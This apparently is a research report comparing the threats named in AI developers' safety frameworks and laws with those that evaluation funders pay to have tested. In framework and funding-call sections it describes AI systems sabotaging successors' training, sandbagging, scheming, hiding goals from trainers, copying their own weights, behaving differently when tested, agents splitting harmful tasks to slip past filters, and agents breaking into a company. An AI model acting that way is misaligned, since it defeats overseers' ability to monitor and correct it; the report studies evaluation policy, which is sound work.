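# Do newly funded AI evaluations test only the threats that AI developers already name?

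## The question and the terms it uses

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, what it tends to do, or how it affects the people who use it. The companies that build the most capable models run such tests themselves, and since 2023 companies, governments and philanthropies have also paid outside organisations to build them. These funders choose which dangers to fund work on, and in the last months of 2024 two of them made very different choices. The AI Safety Fund, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropies finance, issued a call that "focused on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and AI agents", according to *AI Safety Fund* by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that those four companies founded. An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision. The British government's AI Safety Institute, renamed the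 AI Security Institute in February 2025, invited work on how society copes with AI once people deploy it. The institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* lists 20 awards, including studies of workplaces, judicial decisions and smart wearables.

The two schemes had different purposes. When the UK AI Safety Institute announced its grants, it reasoned that risk depends on the systems and infrastructure around a model as well as on the model. Its *Systemic AI Safety Grants* (2024) distinguished this "systemic" safety from "model safety", which included evaluating harmful capabilities. The British scheme was therefore never an evaluation fund, though a few of its projects do evaluate AI agents. The industry fund, the AI Safety Fund, covered more than weapons and hacking. Its *RFP* (2024) on agents also asked for ways to test watermarks on AI-generated media.

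Even so, the difference is large enough to raise a question. Leading developers also centre their safety policies on biological weapons, cyber-attack and AI that acts without supervision. Have the newly funded evaluators settled on the developers' list? If so, did the funding lead them to it, and who is left to test for other threats?

### Evaluations, threat models, taxonomies and frameworks

A dangerous-capability evaluation measures whether an AI model could cause severe harm or help someone else cause it. In October 2024, for example, a team at Anthropic tested a model's hacking ability by having a thousand copies of it try to break into simulated computers and websites and steal data (Mint, *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios*). Other evaluations examine conduct, such as whether a model lies or does things that nobody assigned it. *This is how evaluators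 test if an AI model is safe* (NPR, 2026) also counts reviews of a company's safety procedures as evaluations, but the narrower sense, tests of models, is more useful for comparing lists of threats.

The word "evaluation" covers the whole procedure: the tasks, the conditions, the grading and the reporting. A benchmark is the set of tasks inside it. *Capability evaluations are not on track* uses the terms this way. It is a call for proposals (a funder's published invitation stating which work it will pay for) from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. Some evaluations involve human participants. In an uplift study, researchers compare how well people do a task alone and with a model's help. The AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024) on cybersecurity asked for such studies.

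A threat model is a stated account of who or what causes a harm, by which steps, and what the AI adds. A good test targets the step where the AI's help would matter most. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, for example, developed the Virology Capabilities Test with support from the AI Safety Fund. The worry behind the test, the Frontier Model Forum explained in *Latest from the FMF*, is that a model could enable malicious people to do dangerous virology. A threat model for that worry might be that someone with a little laboratory training tries to grow a virus, the experiment fails for reasons that no textbook explains, and the model supplies the fix that an experienced virologist would have supplied.

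Coefficient Giving would consider funding benchmarks outside its own list only if a specific threat model showed that the capability they measured was necessary for a catastrophe. That condition suits harms with an attacker and a decisive step, but it is probably much less suited to a harm that builds up over millions of ordinary conversations.

A risk taxonomy sorts possible harms into categories. The British institute created a small one when it grouped its 20 projects under seven headings, including misinformation, individual privacy and protecting workers. A heading doesn't explain how a harm comes about, so two lists can share a heading and little else. Under cyber-attack, the UK AI Safety Institute distinguished between finding out whether a model can support an attack and finding out how vulnerable critical infrastructure is to one. The AI Safety Fund's cybersecurity call focused mostly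 on the model, and on whether it could find new vulnerabilities, automate a chain of attacks or adapt existing exploit code. Someone comparing only the headings would count these as the same topic.

A frontier safety framework is a published policy in which a developer names the threats it tests for and states what it will do at given capability levels. Mint reported that in the October 2024 version of its framework, Anthropic committed to delaying a model's release until fixes were in place if evaluations showed the model coming close to, for example, giving significant help with a biological or chemical weapon. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy. Such promises are often called "if-then commitments", and they depend on evaluations because without a trustworthy test, nobody knows whether the "if" condition has been met.

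In the frameworks, CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Autonomy covers models acting without supervision, including automated AI research and self-replication. Loss of control is the risk that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. A framework does not list everything a developer tests. OpenAI (2025) distinguished its work on "frontier risks" from "a wide range of non-frontier risks" that it says it also assesses, so a harm missing from a framework can still have had some attention inside the company.

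### Who pays, and why they want more evaluators

Developers support outside evaluations with money, computing credits and access to their models. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside assessments of long-horizon autonomy, scheming, the feasibility of wet-lab planning and offensive hacking, in addition to the tests under its own framework. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture directly to place evaluators inside the company, and is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money. *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), from the smaller developer Thinking Machines Lab, offered up to $50,000 in credits for research on models whose weights anyone can download. An evaluator that refuses money may still depend on a developer. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a prominent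 nonprofit, says it takes no payment from AI companies, but NPR noted that it disclosed in one of its reports that free computing and access to unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with them.

Industry funds pool developers' money, often with donors' money added. One of them, the AI Safety Fund, holds a little over $10 million. According to the Frontier Model Forum's current *AI Safety Fund* page, an outside institute administered the fund until 2025, when the institute announced its closure and the Forum took over. The fund's calls for proposals stated that it was independent of its funders and that critical views of them would not disqualify a proposal. Governments also pay for evaluations. The British institute evaluates models with its own staff and has requested evaluations from others. The remaining funders are philanthropies such as Coefficient Giving. Legislators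 may create more demand than any of these funders, since California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits, as CalMatters reported in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

They all want more organisations doing this partly because there are so few. In early 2024 METR had 20 employees and was the only safety-testing organisation to have partnered with leading AI companies, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*. In September 2026 the head of Fathom, a nonprofit that lobbies for independent verification, told NPR that the field had grown to a few dozen organisations worldwide. METR was still struggling to hire enough researchers, Business Standard reported in *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*.

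Independence is another reason. Curi (2026) found in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives regard the existing safety groups as too closely tied to the top companies. Some funders also want people who know different things. The British institute hoped to reach "groups we have little awareness of or so far underestimated". When OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators, it spoke of "diverse expertise and approaches", as ITPro quoted in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

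New funding can address some of these reasons without addressing the others. Twenty new teams testing whether models help with bioweapons would ease the shortage of evaluators and might make evaluation more independent, but they would add nothing on a harm that nobody has tested. So it matters what the new entrants choose to work on, and whether they choose differently from the incumbents. New entrants are organisations that begin or expand evaluation work with newly offered funding. Incumbents are the leading developers and the evaluators that already worked with them.

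### Three claims that are easy to run together

A critic who complains that new evaluators "only test what the labs worry about" may be making any of three claims. The first, resemblance, is that the threats funders pay to have tested match those in developers' frameworks. If the match grows over time, it is called convergence. The second, steering, is that funding caused an evaluator to choose a topic it would not otherwise have chosen, in this case one on the developers' list. The third, neglect, is that other harms have few evaluators or none. This claim depends on coverage, which is the amount of evaluation work on a given harm, measured by a stated count.

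Each of these claims can be true without the others. Suppose developers' frameworks name only two threats, biological weapons and cyber-attacks. A fund requests evaluations of only those two and pays ten teams that have worked on them for years, while universities use other money to test how chatbots affect children, hiring and elections. The fund's list matches the developers' list, but no team has changed its topic, and universities are evaluating other harms.

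Suppose a fund invites work on twenty harms, only two of which, including biological threats, are on the developers' list. A team that had planned to study chatbots in schools switches to biology because those grants are the largest. The money has led the team to study a harm on the developers' list, even though the fund's own list is very different. If another team studies chatbots in schools, the switch leaves no harm untested.

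A threat can be neglected without either of these. Funders could ask for work on courts and hospitals and pay teams that were already doing it, and still nobody might test whether chatbots deepen their users' delusions. Research on a harm also doesn't always mean that someone is testing models for it. For example, a government may learn a great deal from a study of how people use smart glasses, even if the study doesn't test any model.

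### Why the lists might match

If the lists do match, we need to explain why funders ask for tests of the threats in the frameworks and why the evaluators they pay work on those threats.

Funders may have copied the threats that developers name, perhaps because a test that fits a developer's existing commitment is more likely to be used. Or something else may have led both groups to the same threats. The same experts may advise both, the evidence may lead anyone who reads it to the same dangers, or a law may require developers to assess a threat and so give funders a reason to pay for tests of it.

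Coefficient Giving's funding call shows how hard it is to tell copying from a shared view. Coefficient Giving credits its list of capabilities to an essay by Karnofsky on "tripwire" capabilities, so the list is copied in a sense, though from an essay rather than a developer's framework. It also thanks Marius Hobbhahn, among others, for comments on drafts. Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, an evaluator that works with OpenAI. These credits could reflect a borrowed list or a small circle of people who had reached the same view together.

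Selection, rather than steering, could explain the evaluators' side of the match, with funders picking applicants who already worked on the topic. The AI Safety Fund's first round went to "solicited grantees", according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. The fund's later cybersecurity call weighed each team's track record in AI safety and cybersecurity, but was also open to newcomers with a well-scoped project. A fund can select grantees this way for years without changing anyone's topic, though it may still change how much work they do and how fast.

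Dates and wording help distinguish copying from a common cause. If a funding call comes out after a developer's framework and repeats its thresholds or odder phrases, copying is likely. A shared source is more likely if funders with no ties to developers had arrived at the same list earlier. Changes to a framework are stronger evidence. When a developer drops a threat, funders who copied should drop it too, while funders who relied on their own judgement should keep funding evaluations of it, unless whatever changed the developer's mind also changed theirs.

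To distinguish selection from steering, we need to know what successful applicants worked on before the grant and, more usefully, what rejected applicants worked on afterwards. If rejected applicants pursue the same topic with other money, the grant probably didn't change what anyone worked on. The British scheme came close to being an experiment that could test this. It drew over 300 applications, of which reviewers shortlisted 82 and the institute funded 20, and the institute had reserved the right to use "partial randomisation" in drawing up the shortlist. When chance decides who gets through, later differences between those applicants and the rest are good evidence of the money's effect. The comparison would still miss the effect on people who changed topic in order to apply, because both groups would include them.

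### What each kind of evidence can establish

Steering is the hardest of the three claims to establish because it depends on what an evaluator would have done without the money, which no published list records. Showing resemblance requires only documents and a fair way to match them. Showing neglect requires counting the tests that exist, and the count depends on how good the search is and will miss tests that developers keep private.

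| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Framework texts | Which threats developers publicly commit to test for, and when each entered or left the list | What else they test, and where the list came from |
| Calls for proposals | What funders offered to pay for, in which words and when | What they then paid for, and why they chose those topics |
| Award lists | Who received money, and for which project | Who else applied, and what the winners would have done otherwise |
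| Coverage surveys | How much evaluation work exists on each harm, by a stated count | Unpublished tests, the quality of the work, and the cause of any gap |
| Case histories | The order of events for one harm: who built the first tests, and who paid | Whether the case is typical |
| Studies of research funding | Whether money changed researchers' topics in other fields, if the study has a sound comparison group | Whether AI evaluators respond in the same way |
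| Theory | What incentives would lead funders and evaluators to do, and when concentrating on a few threats makes sense | Whether any of it happened |

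## What developers' safety frameworks and the law name as threats

### The current lists

Anthropic and OpenAI set thresholds for a handful of threats. Each threshold describes a capability in enough detail that evaluators can try to tell whether a model has it. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the threshold for known weapons if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches the threshold for novel weapons if a well-funded team could use it to develop something at least as destructive as COVID-19 without recruiting one of the few hundred specialists whose help the team would otherwise need.

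Anthropic also has a sabotage threshold for models that people rely on heavily, that have access to sensitive systems, and that are capable enough of independent action and subterfuge to make a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects this to matter first inside AI companies, where a model could interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety. Anthropic has a further threshold for automated research, which it would treat as met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubled and automation was plausibly a major reason.

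OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets High and Critical thresholds for three "Tracked Categories": biological and chemical weapons, cyber-attack and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High threshold in cybersecurity if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches the Critical threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. In self-improvement, a model reaches the High threshold if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as a capable mid-career engineer assisting each of them would. OpenAI also studies "Research Categories", for which it sets no thresholds. These are long-range autonomy, self-replication, the undermining of safeguards, nuclear and radiological weapons, and sandbagging, which is when a model behaves differently in tests than in real use.

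In August 2026, OpenAI promised to revise its Preparedness Framework, which dates from April 2025. By then, OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face, and OpenAI's forthcoming model Astra had shown signs of reaching the Critical cyber threshold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes stronger monitoring, security and alignment work during training, but does not propose a new category of threat.

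OpenAI also has a document for regulators, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026. It explains how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the European Union, and it uses "tiers" where the Preparedness Framework uses thresholds.

| Threat | Anthropic's own policy (July 2026) | OpenAI's own framework (April 2025) | OpenAI's legal framework (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
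| Biological and chemical weapons | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Not emphasised | Watched | Watched |
| Cyber-attack | Not emphasised | Threshold | Threshold |
| Automated AI research | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold, as part of loss of control |
| Other loss of control | Threshold for sabotage | Watched | Provisional threshold |
| Manipulation | Not emphasised | Left to other policies | Named, with no threshold yet |

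Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap (2026) plans for the threats that the company's policy emphasises, which are chemical and biological weapons, sabotage and automated research. The policy does not emphasise cyber-attack, which the roadmap leaves to the company's misuse investigators to catch. The two companies therefore differ on cyber-attack, one of the threats that outsiders most readily associate with both.

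Other developers' lists partly overlap with these. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 had thresholds for CBRN weapons, cyber-attack, harmful manipulation and automated AI research, and took a more exploratory approach to models that might deceive their overseers. Meta's first framework, from February 2025, had thresholds only for cyber-attack and for chemical and biological weapons. xAI's of August 2025 grouped its risks under malicious use and loss of control. METR counted twelve companies with such policies in the December 2025 edition of its comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It found that the policies share a structure, in which developers test whether a model is nearing a dangerous capability and choose protections based on the result. Biological weapons and cyber-attack recur throughout, while the treatment of autonomy varies more.

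### What a threshold commits a developer to

OpenAI promises to have adequate safeguards before it releases a model that reaches High. For Critical, it promises to halt further development until it has specified strong enough safeguards. Anthropic's commitment is looser than it was. Since February 2026, its policy has separated what the company plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. It also says it can't yet give much detail on which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold.

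An evaluation can lead to action even if it doesn't show that a model is dangerous. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not established that the model crossed the CBRN threshold then in force. But the model did clearly better than its predecessor on some of the relevant tests, and some outside testers reported that it behaved differently from any model they had tested before. Anthropic could not rule out the danger, so it applied its stricter protections as a precaution (Anthropic, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). OpenAI describes taking the same approach when it could not rule out that a model had reached a new threshold.

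This makes tests that can rule out a danger very useful to developers, but such tests become less able to do so as models improve. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated research, but added that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. A better test of automated research would be immediately more useful to a developer in that position than a better test of how chatbots affect teenagers' friendships, for example, because no result of the friendship test would change what the developer's framework requires. Evaluators who want developers to act on their findings therefore have a reason to pick a listed threat even if nobody pays them to.

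The category names are also broader than the tests within them. Anthropic's May 2025 threshold covered all four kinds of CBRN weapon, but its filters for Claude Opus 4 initially screened only for content related to biological weapons. By July 2026 its weapons thresholds covered only chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI tracks chemical and biological weapons together, but it prioritizes biological evaluations and uses their results as the indicator for the whole category. Its legal framework has a CBRN heading, but the upper tiers under it describe only biological and chemical threats. An evaluation of radiological threats would fit under that heading, but OpenAI has no threshold that the result could trigger.

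### How a threat gets onto a list

OpenAI is the best case to examine because it publishes its reasons for including a threat. A threat gets a threshold only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* stresses that a threat must meet all five criteria. Whether it does depends mostly on how these words are defined, as two very different hypothetical harms show: a novice builds a biological weapon with a model's help, and doctors slowly lose the ability to read scans because a model does it for them.

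OpenAI calls a risk plausible if it can identify a causal pathway from the capability to a severe harm. It divides the weapon's pathway into five stages, from the idea through acquiring and growing the agent to its release, and tests whether a model gives useful help at each. The harm involving the doctors is also plausible, and its pathway is just as easy to describe. The doctors practise less, their judgement gets worse, they stop catching the model's mistakes, and patients die of conditions that an experienced doctor would have spotted.

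OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. A biological attack could do that, and so could a loss of medical skill across many countries if one counted the deaths over twenty years. OpenAI doesn't specify a time period, so the definition doesn't by itself exclude slow harms.

"Net new" is harder to apply. The outcome must be one that people could not bring about without frontier AI, using the tools available in, for example, 2021. States built biological weapons long before then, but OpenAI asks whether the outcome is new "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost", and a novice building a working weapon would be new. Machines have also eroded people's skills before. Pilots who rely on autopilot, for example, get less practice at flying by hand. The criterion doesn't settle whether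 AI eroding skills in many professions at once would be new in scale or the same problem affecting more people.

The two harms differ in how well tests of a model can measure them. OpenAI needs capability tests that closely track the potential for severe harm. A model's ability to diagnose why a virus culture keeps failing is fairly direct evidence of how much it could help a novice. But a model's accuracy at reading scans is very weak evidence of how much skill doctors will lose. Two hospitals could use the same model, and doctors at the one that made them read every tenth scan unaided might lose hardly any skill. Researchers could measure the loss by following doctors for months or years, but they would be evaluating how people use the model rather than the model alone, and the results would arrive long after the developer had to decide about release.

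The last criterion excludes the doctors' case most clearly. It requires that the severe harm be felt as soon as the outcome occurs, or be inevitable because no feasible remedy exists. People would feel the effects of a biological attack very quickly, and might have no way to stop it. Doctors' skills decline over years, which gives hospitals time to notice the problem, retrain people and change their rules. Some slow harms could still meet the second half of the criterion. If the last generation of doctors who could read scans had retired and nobody was left to teach the skill, the loss might count as irremediable. OpenAI's criteria therefore exclude harms that society would have time to repair, along with harms that nobody can find by testing the model.

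OpenAI doesn't apply these criteria mechanically. It moved nuclear weapons to the watched categories largely because the risk is hard to measure, since nobody can fully study them outside a classified setting. It thought the threat models for long-range autonomy and self-replication were not yet mature enough. It removed persuasion because it judged that the harms did not fit its definition of severe and that many of them needed society-wide solutions. OpenAI has since brought persuasion back under another name in its legal framework.

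OpenAI held AI self-improvement to a looser standard. It tracks self-improvement because capabilities might accelerate in ways that are hard to follow and cause harms that are hard to predict. This pathway to harm is much vaguer than the one from a failed virus culture to an outbreak. Tracking it may still be right, since an acceleration that outran human oversight could be very hard to reverse. But someone had to judge that this pathway was good enough while rejecting the vague pathways for other harms.

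At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, reviews and approves the threat model behind each tracked category. OpenAI says it also draws on academics, independent specialists, the Frontier Model Forum, the US government and legal requirements. Anthropic is less explicit about how it chooses threats. It describes catastrophic risks as the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and wants to keep its policy focused on the ones it prioritises most. Its threshold for automated research covers energy, robotics and weapons development as well as AI, but for now it evaluates only AI research, partly because that is easier to assess.

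For weapons, Anthropic consulted people with biosecurity experience from Deloitte, SecureBio and elsewhere, including at a meeting that the Frontier Model Forum organised. SecureBio has received money from the AI Safety Fund, which the Forum now runs. Some of the organisations that advise developers on which threats to take seriously therefore also receive or hand out money for evaluations. This is one way funders and developers can arrive at the same list of threats without copying each other.

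Developers also borrow from one another. OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's framework informed its five criteria, and that OpenAI's own reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that it hoped others would draw inspiration from its policy. So when several companies name cyber-attack as a threat, they have not each reached that conclusion independently, and their agreement is weaker evidence about the danger than it looks.

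### What developers test outside their frameworks

OpenAI deliberately set a high bar for severe harm in its Preparedness Framework so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and it addresses many lesser harms elsewhere. Outside the framework, it studies the persuasive and "relational" abilities of its models, including their effects on users' emotional well-being. It also works to prevent bias in its products and investigates people who use them for influence operations. Anthropic likewise leaves other concerns to its usage policy and its research on societal impacts. The reports it publishes with new models have included tests of child safety and bias.

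The results of these tests are less binding on release decisions. If OpenAI found that a new model was more biased than the last one, it might well delay the release, but the Preparedness Framework would not require it to.

### How the law defines the threats

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning effects that can spread at scale and harm public health, safety, fundamental rights or society more broadly. This definition is broad enough that it could cover the doctors' lost skills. The EU's Code of Practice, which sets out how a provider can comply, gives priority to four risks. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) lists them as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, cyber offence, loss of control and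 harmful manipulation.

Harmful manipulation is the only one of the four missing from both Anthropic's emphasised threats and OpenAI's tracked ones. It means enabling someone to distort what people do or believe, through persuasion, deception or personal targeting aimed at large populations or powerful decision-makers. An election campaign run by bots fits this definition well, but a chatbot that gradually deepens a lonely user's delusions does not, because nobody is aiming at a population, even if the same thing happens to thousands of users. The Code's list of categories is open-ended, though. The *Safety Security Framework* (2025), a company framework that METR keeps on its website, assesses the same four risks and then looks for any others specific to the model.

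California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is narrower. It defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a model materially contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, carrying out a cyber-attack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The law does not list manipulation. New York legislators first passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a similar definition and a threshold of 100 people. The governor signed it that December after agreeing with them to bring it closer to California's.

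California's threshold for severity is far lower than OpenAI's. A cyber-attack that destroyed $5 billion of property would qualify under the statute but fall well short of the hundreds of billions in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The statute still excludes diffuse harms, though, because it requires a "single incident". If doctors' fading skills caused 10,000 deaths over twenty years across thousands of hospitals, the deaths would not qualify, because no single incident would have caused them. OpenAI's requirement that a harm be instantaneous or irremediable has much the same effect, but the statute makes no exception for irremediable harms.

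Companies have responded to these laws by writing extra documents. OpenAI (2026) calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and says the Frontier Governance Framework applies relevant parts of it to particular legal duties. The Frontier Governance Framework's middle tier for CBRN repeats the High threshold for biological and chemical weapons almost word for word, and its top tier for cyber-attack does the same with the Critical threshold. For these threats, OpenAI responded to the law by restating its existing thresholds without changing their substance.

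OpenAI had no manipulation threshold to reuse and has not yet written one. It calls its approach exploratory and argues that monitoring after release may work better than evaluation beforehand. This is reasonable for influence operations, which depend on what many accounts do together over time. OpenAI's approach also means that a legal category can exist for a while without creating much demand for tests.

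Outside researchers have been less hesitant. Emmerson and colleagues sorted 19 public benchmarks under the Code's four risks and scored 18 models on all four, including manipulation. But when they reworded test items and asked a human rater whether each new version still tested the same harm, the rate of agreement was lowest for manipulation. Their project is a small example of evaluators organising their work around a list taken from the law.

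Anthropic also addresses SB 53 in a separate compliance document. Nathan Calvin, whose complaints about the company appear in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, called the document a weaker alternative to the Responsible Scaling Policy, with no binding provisions on models that Anthropic uses internally. If he is right, the compliance document is a poor guide to what Anthropic has promised, and the Responsible Scaling Policy is the better source for comparing Anthropic's list of threats with funders' lists.

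### Whether the frameworks or the laws came first

The developers' frameworks came before the law. Anthropic first published its policy in September 2023, and OpenAI introduced its framework late that year. The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, but the Code of Practice with its four risks, SB 53 and the RAISE Act all date from 2025. OpenAI traces the idea of a responsible scaling policy to METR, so an evaluator helped design the format developers now use to announce what they want evaluated.

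The list of threats is older than the safety frameworks. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, outside testers examined it for help with CBRN weapons, increased cyber risk, risks from its use of tools, and self-replication, according to OpenAI's account for that year's AI Safety Summit in Britain. In October 2023, an executive order by President Biden singled out models that could help with CBRN weapons, conduct powerful cyber-attacks or evade human control.

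The final Code and SB 53 did not exist in late 2024, so they cannot have shaped the AI Safety Fund's calls from that time. The developers' frameworks could have, but a funder could also have chosen the same threats without reading a framework. By then, those threats had been in an American executive order for a year and in the work of outside testers for longer.

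## What funders asked evaluators to test

### The calls and the money behind them

Between November 2023 and June 2026, philanthropies, companies and governments published more than ten invitations to evaluate AI models or study their risks. Coefficient Giving, then named Open Philanthropy, opened two calls on 10 November 2023 (Cotra, 2023, *Two New Requests for Proposals*). It granted $25 million through one, for benchmarks that show how well AI agents do consequential real-world tasks, and $2 million through the other, for wider studies of what language models might do to the world, including forecasts of their economic effects. It has since closed both calls. Early in 2025, it invited a new round of proposals on capability evaluations, at $200,000 to $5 million a grant, in a notice on the Effective Altruism Forum.

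The first call from a developer was Anthropic's *A new initiative for developing third-party model evaluations*, which offered in July 2024 to pay outside organisations but stated no budget. In November the AI Safety Fund opened calls on biosecurity and cybersecurity. It planned to fund eight to ten projects across the two at $350,000 to $600,000 each, or $2.8 million to $6 million in total. In December it added a call on AI agents and synthetic media, offering up to $500,000 per project.

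The British government offered more than that for systemic safety grants, up to £8.5 million in May 2024, according to its *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding*. In March 2025 the newly renamed AI Security Institute opened a £5 million Challenge Fund, according to the UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*. The same year the European Union's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, prepared a tender worth €9.08 million, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*.

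Two more calls opened in June 2026. Google DeepMind and four partners offered up to $10 million for research on how large numbers of AI agents behave together (*Investing in multi-agent AI safety research*, 2026). The partners are the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) and Google's charitable arm. In the United States, the military research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation (NSF) launched AI Forge, a programme for university teams. Griffin put its projects at roughly $750,000 to $3 million each, for up to a year (*DARPA and NSF Just Launched AI Forge*, 2026). The programme's first cycle had closed by August, and GovSignals' *AI Forge* gave no dates for the next.

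### Weapons and hacking

A team planning to test AI models' hacking abilities could have sent much the same proposal to three funders. Anthropic wanted to know whether models can find vulnerabilities, write code that exploits them and move from one compromised machine to the next, as sophisticated attackers do. In 2025 Coefficient Giving wanted benchmarks that cover the entire "kill chain", the steps from choosing a target to doing the damage, and scores that show which kinds of attacker a model can match. The AI Safety Fund wanted nearly the same thing, tests of whether models can find new vulnerabilities and automate attack chains. OpenAI's thresholds for cyber-attack describe very similar capabilities.

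The AI Safety Fund also asked for evaluations of phishing and other "human-centric" attacks, which those thresholds leave out, and wanted psychologists and behavioural scientists to help build them. A model that is mediocre at hacking might still persuade an employee to reveal a password. The fund also wanted better methods of forecasting how AI will affect the cost and number of attacks, which depend on attackers and their budgets as much as on models.

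The calls differ more on weapons. Anthropic invited evaluations in all four CBRN fields (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) and named two capabilities: helping people create such weapons, and designing new and more harmful ones. Of these fields, the AI Safety Fund covered only biology, but in more detail. Four of its six topics were about measuring dangers: hiding a weapons project from outside laboratories that might unwittingly do part of the work, using specialised biological design software, assisting with research, and obtaining pathogens. The other two were about protections, such as removing dangerous knowledge from a model.

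Coefficient Giving's 2025 call had no line on CBRN weapons, which is surprising for a funder worried about global catastrophes. Two choices may explain the gap. The call invited benchmarks only for AI agents, so a question-and-answer test of virology would not have qualified. It also treated AI research as a useful stand-in for research in biology, chemistry and weapons development, because the funder expected models to become good at AI research first.

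A team with a biological benchmark for agents could still have applied under the funder's exception for capabilities backed by a specific threat model. Few subjects meet that condition more easily than biological weapons. The funder's 2023 call had also paid for LAB-Bench, a benchmark of laboratory-science skills that the British and American AI safety institutes used to test new models before release. The omission of biological weapons from the list is therefore weak evidence that the funder thought them unimportant, though it does show that the drafters did not simply copy the frameworks' lists.

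### Systems that act on their own

Three of the calls covered automated AI research. Anthropic wanted tests that would show whether a model performs at the level of a junior, median or expert research engineer. In 2023, Open Philanthropy wanted benchmarks that could show whether agents would "hugely accelerate" technological research, especially AI research. Its 2025 call listed AI research first.

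Anthropic and Coefficient Giving used similar words for rather different worries about other forms of autonomy, though both were thinking of loss of control. Anthropic asked whether a model could acquire money and computing power, copy its own weights out of the company, or hide dangerous goals from the people training it. Coefficient Giving asked about a model's ability to win in unfamiliar competitive settings and to undermine human oversight, for example through scheming or persuasion.

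The AI Safety Fund's call on agents focused more on everyday management. It invited proposals for ways to prove which agent is acting, record who has modified it and detect tampering, and for work on unexpected behaviour and human oversight. A company using a hundred AI agents to make purchases would want nearly all of this even if it never worried about self-replication. All of these funders were interested in autonomous AI, but an evaluation that suited one might have been useless to another.

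The 2026 multi-agent call differed most from the frameworks. Google DeepMind pointed out that most safety evaluations examine one model at a time, and the partners wanted to know what happens when agents with different owners interact. If safety filters stop any single agent from carrying out a harmful task, a group might still complete it by dividing it into steps so small that no filter blocks them. Thousands of trading agents, each behaving sensibly, might also set off an unpredictable burst of economic activity. The partners also wanted realistic simulated marketplaces for studying such failures safely.

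British and American government funders often named remedies, while other funders named harms. The Challenge Fund's four priorities were safeguards against misuse, control protocols, alignment of AI with human intentions, and resilient systems and infrastructure, according to UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute launches Challenge Fund*. AI Forge covers interpretability (explaining why a model does what it does), control, and what NSF describes as keeping AI working under deliberate attack. Much of this work would help with many threats. For example, a method for pausing an agent mid-task is useful whether the agent is hacking a bank or sending the wrong invoices.

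DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) names some specific dangers, including an agent that leaks information between levels of military classification and a rogue "AI scientist" that does physical or digital harm. Two of its ten research challenges under interpretability and control are about evaluation itself. One concerns AI-generated science that human experts can no longer judge. The other concerns agents that recognise a test and behave differently in it, so their results don't predict how they will perform on a mission.

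### Harms to users, workers and institutions

Anthropic's call is the clearest evidence that developers also pay for tests of harms short of catastrophe. Anthropic invited evaluations of harmful bias, discrimination, over-reliance, dependence, attachment, psychological influence, economic effects and homogenisation, which presumably meant people's ideas or writing becoming more alike. These harms were not on the list tied to the company's safety levels, but they fell within one of the call's three "highest priority" areas, alongside harder science questions and tests in more languages.

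In the same document, Anthropic suggested that a good safety evaluation should ideally convince experts that a model with a high score could cause a major incident. Such evaluations would have difficulty meeting that standard. A virology test might meet it, but a test of how attached users become to a chatbot probably could not. The advice did not disqualify anyone, but a team deciding which of two proposals to write could easily have chosen the one that fit it better.

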